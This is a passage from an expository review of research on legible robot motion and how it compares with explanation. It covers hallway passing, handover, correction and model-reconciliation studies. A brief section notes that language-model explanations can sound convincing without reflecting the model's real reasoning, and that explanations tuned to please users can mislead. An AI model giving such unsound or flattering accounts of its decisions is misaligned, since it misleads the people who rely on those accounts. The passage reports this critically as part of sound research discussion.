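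The fixed-side strategy helps rule out the alternative explanation that people simply liked a robot that followed their passing convention. Across all strategies, the person and robot passed on the same conventional side in 69% of encounters. With the fixed-side strategy, they did so in only 51%, because the researchers had assigned the side at random. The strategy still produced clearance about a second earlier than giving no signal.

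### When the next action becomes the goal

Passing on one side is an action the robot will take in the next few seconds, on its way to the end of the hallway. A pedestrian who knows the destination still can't predict the side, because left and right may be equally efficient. This looks like a problem of predictability, since the pedestrian knows the goal but not the next movement.

Goyal and colleagues applied the mathematics of legibility to a robot passing a pedestrian in a hallway by treating each passing side as a goal. They placed one artificial target to the left of the hallway's end and another to the right. The robot then moved so that the pedestrian could tell from the start of its swerve which target it was heading for.

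Passing on the left can be both a goal and an action, because a step is a goal or an action only in relation to another step. When someone makes coffee, fetching water is an action towards the coffee and also the goal of reaching for the tap. The distinction between inferring goals and predicting actions still works as long as researchers say which step people need to know about. Making the passing side legible comes close to readability in the everyday sense.

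If the passing side is treated as a goal, that goal can also change during the encounter, because the pedestrian chooses a side too. In the planner that Bastarache and colleagues tested in simulation, the robot keeps updating its intended side to whichever is most probable given its movement so far. It also shifts weight from legibility to predictability as the side becomes clear. With their settings, legibility gets 96% of the weight when left and right are equally probable, and 58% when one side is ahead by 20 percentage points. When the lead is 50 points or more, the robot aims only for predictability.

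Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, studied a task in which the robot and the person must pass an obstacle on the same side. In their laboratory experiment, 24 people each carried an object past an obstacle with a mobile robot. Neither the person nor the robot had a fixed role as leader, so they had to agree on a side through how they moved the object.

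The robot used entropy to estimate how uncertain the person was about the side. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 if the two sides are equally probable and 0.33 if one has a 90% probability. It is the same whichever side is more probable, so the robot gained from reducing the uncertainty without having to insist on a particular side. Teams performed better with this controller than with controllers that could not communicate, and people found the robot more fluent and competent. The person and the robot reached a decision together, whereas an ordinary legible robot reveals a goal it already has.

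In a handover, people may have to infer what they themselves should do, so *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) extends legibility to cover the "action requirements" of the task. Participants took a small object from a robot and put it in a receptacle. The researchers examined how participants' performance was affected by when they received information about the required pickup orientation.

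### Distracted walkers

In their second hallway experiment, Goyal and colleagues asked 45 new participants to listen to a spoken passage through earbuds and answer questions about it on a phone while they walked. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive-side strategy or no signal. The researchers compared the results with the data on these three strategies from the first experiment.

The task did distract people, who reported more mental demand than the undistracted group (8.6 against 4.1 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly (0.96 metres per second against 1.11). Their ratings no longer differed significantly between strategies. But they still walked more smoothly with Social Momentum than with no signal (p < 0.05), and clearance came earlier (2.35 seconds before the closest approach, against 0.81). With the adaptive-side strategy, clearance came 1.78 seconds before the closest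 approach.

The distracted participants may have responded to the robot's movement without noticing it enough to rate it differently. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people rely on simple cues at the edge of their attention. But with all three strategies, even no signal, clearance came earlier than in the first experiment. Distraction seems unlikely to have helped people understand the robot sooner, so they may just have walked more cautiously. The results show that legible motion can still make an encounter with a distracted person smoother, but not that the person inferred the passing side.

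Goyal and colleagues had expected legible motion to matter more when people were distracted, because the task would be harder. They found no evidence of this, as the advantage of Social Momentum over no signal was about the same for distracted and undistracted people. Among distracted people, the advantage was larger for those who walked faster, but the overall test for an effect of speed was not significant.

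The distraction was also fairly mild. About 91% of participants answered all the questions correctly, and the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second. Someone typing a message might not look up at all, in which case the robot's movement could not be legible to them.

### Several people, and people who correct the robot

A movement that is clear to one person may be unclear to someone standing elsewhere. In *Using Legibility to Improve Interactions with Agents during Multi-User Interactions* (Faria, 2023), a two-armed Baxter robot poured water for 33 people in groups of three. Each person had to work out whether the robot was about to fill their cup or someone else's.

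Legible and predictable motion did not differ significantly in how soon people understood the robot or how many mistakes they made. Legible motion tended to help the person whose cup was next, but this tendency almost disappeared for the others. People were significantly faster with a hybrid, in which, for each cup, the robot moved legibly if there was free space on one side and more directly if other cups were in the way or the goal was already obvious. This fits the theory's prediction that exaggeration won't help when the true goal lies between two others.

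Faria later proposed scoring each movement by its average legibility from everyone's point of view. A movement can still score well on this average when it is very clear to two people but misleading to the third.

People may also have to stop a robot that is heading for the wrong goal. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. They could push the arm to a different hole if they thought it was making a mistake. The robot's movements were legible, predictable or deliberately misleading, and its plans were correct in either 75% or 25% of the 64 trials.

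People were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot and to make unnecessary ones to a competent robot. The researchers had expected the reverse, with people trusting the competent robot too much and missing its mistakes, and correcting the incompetent one unnecessarily. With both legible and predictable motion, people were also more sensitive to poor behaviour from the competent robot. Their actions therefore depended on the robot's past performance as well as its current movement. A robot that treats every correction as proof that it chose the wrong goal could draw the wrong conclusion, however clearly it had shown that goal.

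### Collaborative tests of PoL-MDP

Faria's thesis also tests PoL-MDP in a collaborative task, but both partners are computer programs. They collect food in an order that only the leader knows, as in the simulation described earlier. On a seven-by-seven grid, teams with a legible leader needed about 46 steps, compared with 51 for teams with an optimal leader. With a legible leader, the follower identified the next piece of food after about two steps instead of three. On the smallest grid, five by five, the difference in total steps was not significant.

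In 2025, Faria and colleagues added grids of ten by ten cells or more. On these grids, followers with a legible leader were uncertain for roughly 8 to 17 fewer steps per piece of food. The researchers also tested a pursuit task, in which two hunters had to catch seven prey that moved away from them. On a grid of ten by ten cells, hunters with a legible leader needed about 90 steps, compared with 113 with an optimal leader. On larger grids, a legible leader no longer reduced the total number of steps, although on the middle-sized grid the follower still identified the next prey sooner.

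Faria and colleagues suggest that an optimal leader's direct approach gives the prey less time to group together, which offsets the benefit of a legible leader. In pursuit, the prey keep moving while a legible leader makes its detour, whereas food stays where it is.

These simulations don't show that PoL-MDP would help a person to the same extent. The simulated follower acted on its inference immediately, whereas participants in the tea experiment sometimes looked back to check. The 150 online participants who inferred goals from PoL-MDP's behaviour only watched videos, so we don't know how well they would have worked with the robot.

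### Small groups and short sessions

Most of these experiments had few participants. The tea experiment had 18, the test of legible assistance with a real arm had 15, and the correction experiment had 10 in each condition. Comparing each person's performance under several conditions makes a small group more informative, and 18 people were enough to detect a 33% reduction in coordination time but too few to precisely estimate a small change in total time. The Baxter experiment had 33 people but only 11 groups, and members of a group could influence one another.

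The participants were also fairly similar to one another. In the hallway experiments, their average ages were 22 and 24, and those in the first were recruited through university mailing lists. Older people, or people who find it hard to change direction quickly, might need an earlier signal or a wider gap.

Dragan and colleagues suspect that the laboratory setting led participants to trust the robot too much, which could explain why they worked so calmly beside an erratic arm. The robots were also slow. In the test of legible assistance, the arm moved at no more than 5 centimetres per second. A faster robot would leave people less time to interpret an exaggerated movement and act on it, but would also give them more reason to pay attention.

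It is hard to predict whether the benefits would last, because participants used the robots only briefly. In the tea experiment, they filled four orders with each kind of motion after one practice round, and the first hallway experiment took at most 40 minutes per person. After a month with the same robot, people might trust their first inference and stop looking back, so legible motion could save more time than it did in the laboratory. But they might also learn to recognise small differences at the start of efficient movements, which would make exaggeration unnecessary. Dragan and colleagues left open whether people would come to expect legible motion. Goyal and colleagues are now moving their hallway system into a university building, where the robot will meet ordinary crowds.

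## Legible behaviour compared with explanation

A robot could save the person at the tea table some guessing by announcing that it is about to take the green cup. It could also give a reason, such as a customer having ordered the tea that goes with it. Only the reason is an explanation in the strict sense. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* defines explainability as an autonomous agent's ability to produce records of its decisions and understandable reasoning for them. It contrasts this with a car's turn signal, which shows other drivers that the car is about to turn right, but not why.

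### Five points of comparison

| | Legible behaviour | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the robot after? | Why did it do that, or how did it decide? |
| Channel | The behaviour that carries out the task | A separate message, such as speech or text |
| Timing | During the action, preferably early | Before, during or after the action |
| Audience | Anyone who can see the robot | Anyone who can receive and understand the message, often an operator or developer |
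| What adapts | The robot's behaviour | The person's model of the robot |

These typical cases all have exceptions. People often work out the reason for themselves once they know the goal. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) describes transparency as mostly concerned with what a robot does and how, which helps people infer why. Someone who has just taken an order for tea in the green cup will think they know why the arm is reaching for it, but they will be wrong if the arm takes whichever cup is nearest.

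Behaviour can also reveal a reason. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* gives the example of a robot opening a door, which shows anyone watching that the door was unlocked. Observers who wondered why the robot was heading for a door they thought was locked no longer need a message. Conversely, a display that reads "TURNING LEFT" is a separate message but contains no reason. Researchers also disagree on which channels count as explicit. Persiani and Hellström call communication through behaviour implicit, while *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* lists motion among the cues for explicit communication.

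The timing of an explanation matters most when something is going wrong. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* discusses a self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian crossing in front of it. An explanation after the accident can help investigators and regulators but can't prevent the accident. If the car tells its passenger beforehand that it will drive on because it has detected nobody, the passenger can use the emergency brake. Legible movement would be less useful here. A steady speed would show that the car was going to drive on, but the passenger might assume that it had detected the pedestrian and had enough room.

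Legible behaviour and explanation also serve different audiences. After an accident, an operator or a court may have access to the robot's records, but someone who passed it on the pavement usually won't. The robot could explain itself aloud as it goes by, but that person may be on the phone, near noisy construction work or unable to understand its language. Legible movement needs no shared language, and it may be easier for non-experts to follow because it conveys less information. Developers looking for a fault, however, will accept a long technical explanation.

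Legible movement helps people only if they see it, but a robot's efforts to stay visible can backfire. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a robot tries to be legible by staying near the centre of a person's field of view while they wait for a bus. It gets in the way when they try to read the bus numbers, and its single-minded attention frightens them.

### Changing the plan or changing the model

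A robot's behaviour may puzzle a person because the robot's model of the task differs from the one the person expects it to use. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes two remedies. The robot can choose a plan that fits the person's model, which is explicable behaviour. Or it can keep its own best plan and tell the person the facts that make that plan sensible. Planning researchers call this correction of the person's model "model reconciliation".

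A robot behaving legibly changes its plan in order to change what a person believes. The book therefore groups legible behaviour with explanation as "model-communication", and explicable and predictable behaviour as "model-following". Legible behaviour and explanation still differ in practice, because movement mostly helps a person choose among possibilities they already have in mind, whereas a message can add a fact they had never considered.

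The book's main example is a rescue robot in a damaged building, with a commander outside who relies on an old map. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a fallen ceiling blocks the main corridor, but the commander doesn't know this. The commander also wrongly believes that fire blocks the east corridor. The robot and the commander both know about a third passage, where the robot would have to clear some rubble.

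| Route | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the commander's model |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | Impossible | 10 |
| East corridor | 14 | Impossible |
| Passage with rubble | 20 | 20 |

The robot's best route is the east corridor. The commander expects it to take the main corridor, so the detour looks like a mistake. If there are other rooms to the east, the commander may also infer the wrong goal.

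The robot would have to clear the rubble to fit the commander's model as closely as it can. That route is at least possible in the commander's model, although it costs 10 more than the expected one. It also costs the robot 6 more than the east corridor.

If the robot takes the east corridor and explains its choice, it has to mention two facts. If the commander hears only that the main corridor is impassable, they will expect the robot to clear the rubble. If they hear only that the east corridor is clear, they will still think the main corridor would save 4 units. Once they know both facts, no other route looks better to them than the east corridor. The book calls an explanation "complete" if it leaves no other route looking better than the robot's, and "minimally complete" if no shorter explanation is complete.

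The robot can also weigh changing its plan against explaining it. The book adds up three costs:

total cost = α × cost of the plan + β × cost of explaining + γ × remaining inexplicability

Suppose all three weights are 1, and the remaining inexplicability is the extra cost that the commander still sees in the robot's route. If communicating each fact adds 1 to the total, the robot should take the east corridor and explain both facts, for a total of 14 + 2 = 16. If each fact adds 15, perhaps because the radio link is poor, the robot should clear the rubble and say nothing, for a total of 20 + 10 = 30. If each fact adds 6, the robot should take the east corridor and mention only that this corridor is clear, for a total of 14 + 6 + 4 = 24. The commander then still thinks the main corridor would have been slightly better.

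Explanation becomes more attractive if the robot makes the same trip again, because the commander needs to hear each fact only once. Even at 15 per fact, two trips through the east corridor total 51 (15 + 2 × (14 + 4)) if the robot mentions that it is clear, compared with 60 for two silent trips through the rubble. According to the book, the need for explanations should similarly fall as a person's model becomes more accurate, which is how long-time collaborators come to work together without words.

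A minimally complete explanation may stop working when the person learns more. The book's example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it could topple over. Its tuck action does both. A user who doesn't know about these requirements sees no reason for the robot to tuck in its arm before carrying a block to another place. Telling this user that the robot can't drive with its arm out is enough.

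But suppose the user later learns that the torso must also be down before the robot drives, without learning that tucking the arm lowers it. The plan will then seem to lack a step. A more robust explanation is that the robot has to lower its torso before driving, and that tucking the arm does this. This explanation contains two facts instead of one, but nothing else the user could learn about the robot's model would make the plan look wrong again.

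*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that, in earlier studies that used maps, people understood explanations based on model reconciliation and considered them necessary. It questions whether a robot's plan must be optimal before the robot can explain it. In hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change, no algorithm can find an optimal plan in every case.

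The rescue example also assumes that the robot knows exactly what the commander believes. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) considers this unrealistic for robots that assist people, because users would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe. Its system gives a large language model the user's question and the robot's information, and has it predict where the user's and the robot's models differ.

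### Broad and narrow definitions of explainability

Whether legible movement counts as a kind of explainability depends on the definition. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed how researchers had used "explainability" and related terms over about ten years. Their keyword search found 263 papers, of which they kept 32 as relevant. "Transparency" was the most common term in the titles, followed by "explainability". A few used "expressivity", "understandability", "predictability" or "communicability".

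The terms differed more than their definitions, which all concerned an agent's capacity to reveal to a person something about its inner workings, such as its intent, plan or policy. Wallkötter and colleagues therefore define explainability as agents' ability to provide information about their inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why they behave as they do. Legible movement fits this definition because it reveals intent, and the review mentions it as one approach.

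Persiani and Hellström treat legible, predictable and explicable behaviour as implicit communication of intention, and explanations as explicit communication. They distinguish both from interpretability in machine learning, which generally means enough insight into a system's mechanisms for an expert to understand its decisions by inspecting it. Researchers can, for example, visualise which features a neural network attends to when it chooses an action, or train a simpler decision tree to approximate the network. Such methods have been useful in health care and in decisions about loans and hiring, where an expert has time to study the results. A person next to a moving robot arm doesn't have that time, and may know nothing about the model.

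Mazzola, Ali and colleagues make a similar three-way distinction in their position paper *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025). They use "legibility" for movements that clearly express intended actions, "explainability" for communicating how the robot makes decisions, and "interpretability" for displaying how its AI works internally. They treat all three as parts of transparency.

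The broad definition is useful to a designer who wants people to understand a robot, because a gesture, a light or a sentence may work equally well. The narrow one is better for judging claims about a particular robot. Under the broad definition, a manufacturer could truthfully call a robot explainable because its movements are legible, and a buyer might then expect it to answer questions about its decisions.

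### One without the other

Suppose a neural network controls the arm at the tea table. The arm swings wide as it reaches for the green cup, and everyone watching can name the cup almost at once. The movement is highly legible, but nobody can explain why the network chose green, even though its engineers can list every number in it.

Persiani and Hellström showed in simulation that legibility doesn't require understanding how a network works internally. They made the behaviour of their agent in the coloured tunnel more legible without analysing the deep neural network it used.

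Suppose a planner controls the arm and records a full and accurate justification for the movement: a customer ordered the tea that goes with the green cup, the cup is within reach, and a straight path is the most efficient. If the cups are close together, the start of that path barely shows which one the arm is reaching for. A justification in a log file doesn't help the person who has to fetch the tea. If the robot displayed the justification before the arm moved, the person would know the goal immediately, but the movement itself would be no more legible.

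The reasons a robot gives may not explain its decision. The neural-network arm could use a language model to produce a plausible account, such as that the green cup was closer. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can be convincing without accurately reflecting the internal reasoning. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* describes such explanations as lacking soundness, the guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. If a system says it refused a loan for lack of collateral, and that explanation is sound, it will reverse the decision once the applicant provides collateral. The book also advises against training systems to give whatever explanations please their users, because people can be satisfied with a misleading account that they want to hear.

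### Movement and messages on the same robot

When Cohen and colleagues asked people to predict what the robot Spot would do next, 14% of predictions were correct without a signal, 44% with body movement and 88% with text. Their 78 video clips showed Spot at a crosswalk, turning, passing a pedestrian or starting to move. In the body-language clips, it leaned or moved its arm in the direction it would turn, or bowed, crouched or sat to give way. Text and speech used identical phrases. Some clips combined signals that agreed, and others combined conflicting ones, such as text announcing a right turn while the body turned left.

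Speech and text made people more accurate and more confident. Average confidence was above 5.5 out of 7 with speech or text, compared with about 4.7 without a signal. Adding a matching signal to speech, text or lights made people slightly more confident but not more accurate. Confidence was highest, at about 6.1, when two explicit signals agreed. Conflicting signals lowered confidence, especially when body movement contradicted another signal, but not below the level without a signal. Average trust was about 4.5 out of 7 without a signal and above 5 with text or speech, although the differences in trust were not statistically significant.

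None of the messages gave a reason, so the experiment doesn't compare legible movement with explanation. It shows only that words conveyed the next action better than these particular gestures did. Movement might be able to convey more than it did here, because the researchers hadn't optimised Spot's movements for legibility.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots make themselves intelligible mainly through movement. Lights, sounds or words should clarify movement that remains ambiguous, but not compensate for behaviour that people can't follow. A robot's movement is visible whether or not it has a display, while text works only for people who can see the display and read the language, and speech can be hard to hear over noise. These limits are a reason to rely mainly on movement, even though Cohen and colleagues' accuracy figures might seem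 to favour the opposite approach.

The same paper points out that jitter or an abrupt change of plan can surprise people even when they know a robot's goal. If the robot can't resolve an ambiguity through movement, the paper recommends that it give way or ask for clarification.

### When people want a reason

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, studied how the demand for explanations depends on whether behaviour is expected. In their introductory example, a user asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it because it can't open the door while holding something.

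Thirty-three people from several academic institutions were given a picture of a kitchen and written descriptions of up to six such scenarios. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated how useful six possible explanations were.

Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the analysis used the ratings as given, the results imply that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised would want an explanation, compared with about 89% of those who chose the middle of the scale. The analysis appears to treat 120 answers from 33 people as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Even so, the result supports the idea that explicable behaviour reduces the need for explanations.

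| What the explanation contained | Usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| The unexpected action | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The key circumstances behind the action | 4.38 |
| The key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |

The low score for the overall goal matters because legible movement usually conveys the goal. But participants already knew the task from the scenario, so hearing the goal again added nothing. Someone who walked into the kitchen halfway through might find it much more useful. The study therefore suggests that legible movement can't replace an explanation when people already know the goal and want to know why the robot is pursuing it in an odd way. The study included no legible movement or real robot, so it can't show how well legible movement and explanation would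 work together.

Wang and colleagues used the results to design a robot that decides when to explain. For each action, it keeps a list of the actions that the user expects next. If its next action isn't on the list, it explains that action and adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists explains everything once. It can also keep separate lists for different people, since the person who asked it to clean the kitchen knows why it is going there and a housemate may not. The lists are a simple model of the observer, which the robot uses to choose its messages instead of its movements. The robot treats an action as expected after a single explanation, which may be optimistic.

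A robot's appearance may also affect which reasons people consider good. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people who saw more human-like robots less often expected them to cite a user's instructions, possibly because people regard such robots less as tools that take orders. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites earlier research in which robots' explanations failed to improve people's understanding or decisions, although explanations at several levels of detail have helped.

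### What a legibility score leaves out

A legibility score measures how confidently an observer correctly infers the robot's current goal, not whether that goal is a good one. If the arm at the tea table misrecognised the order and reaches unmistakably for the wrong cup, it scores as high as it would for reaching just as clearly for the right one. The observer may notice the mistake sooner, which is valuable, but only because they know what the customer ordered.

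The legibility score also doesn't depend on the robot's reasons. The arm might choose the green cup because it was told to, because that cup is nearest, or because the camera can't detect red. The same movement gets the same score in each case, but what the arm does after someone swaps the cups depends on the reason. Similarly, two cleaning policies can produce indistinguishable behaviour until the floor gets wet.

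A sound explanation can help an observer predict what a robot will do in situations the observer hasn't seen. A commander who knows that the rescue robot went east because a fallen ceiling blocked the main corridor can expect it to use that corridor once someone has cleared it. A commander who has only watched the robot reach its room might conclude that it always goes east, even if its movement was legible.

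Explanations can leave out important reasons too. Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered (2025), in *Who Am I Dealing With?*, imagine a robot that takes a route past several advertisements to reach a flag. The robot can truthfully explain that it is too wide for a narrow passage on the shorter route. This explanation makes the chosen route optimal in the user's model, but it omits that the designer narrowed the passage with boxes so that the robot and its operator would go past the advertisements.

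Caglar and colleagues therefore add an explanation of the designer's influence. It first shows that every optimal route in the present surroundings passes the advertisements. It then identifies a change the designer could have made, such as leaving out the boxes, that would have allowed an optimal route avoiding the advertisements, though such a change doesn't always exist. Because designers may want to conceal their influence, Caglar and colleagues expect this kind of explanation to come from an independent program that the user runs. Someone currently has to give that program a hypothesis about what the designer wanted.
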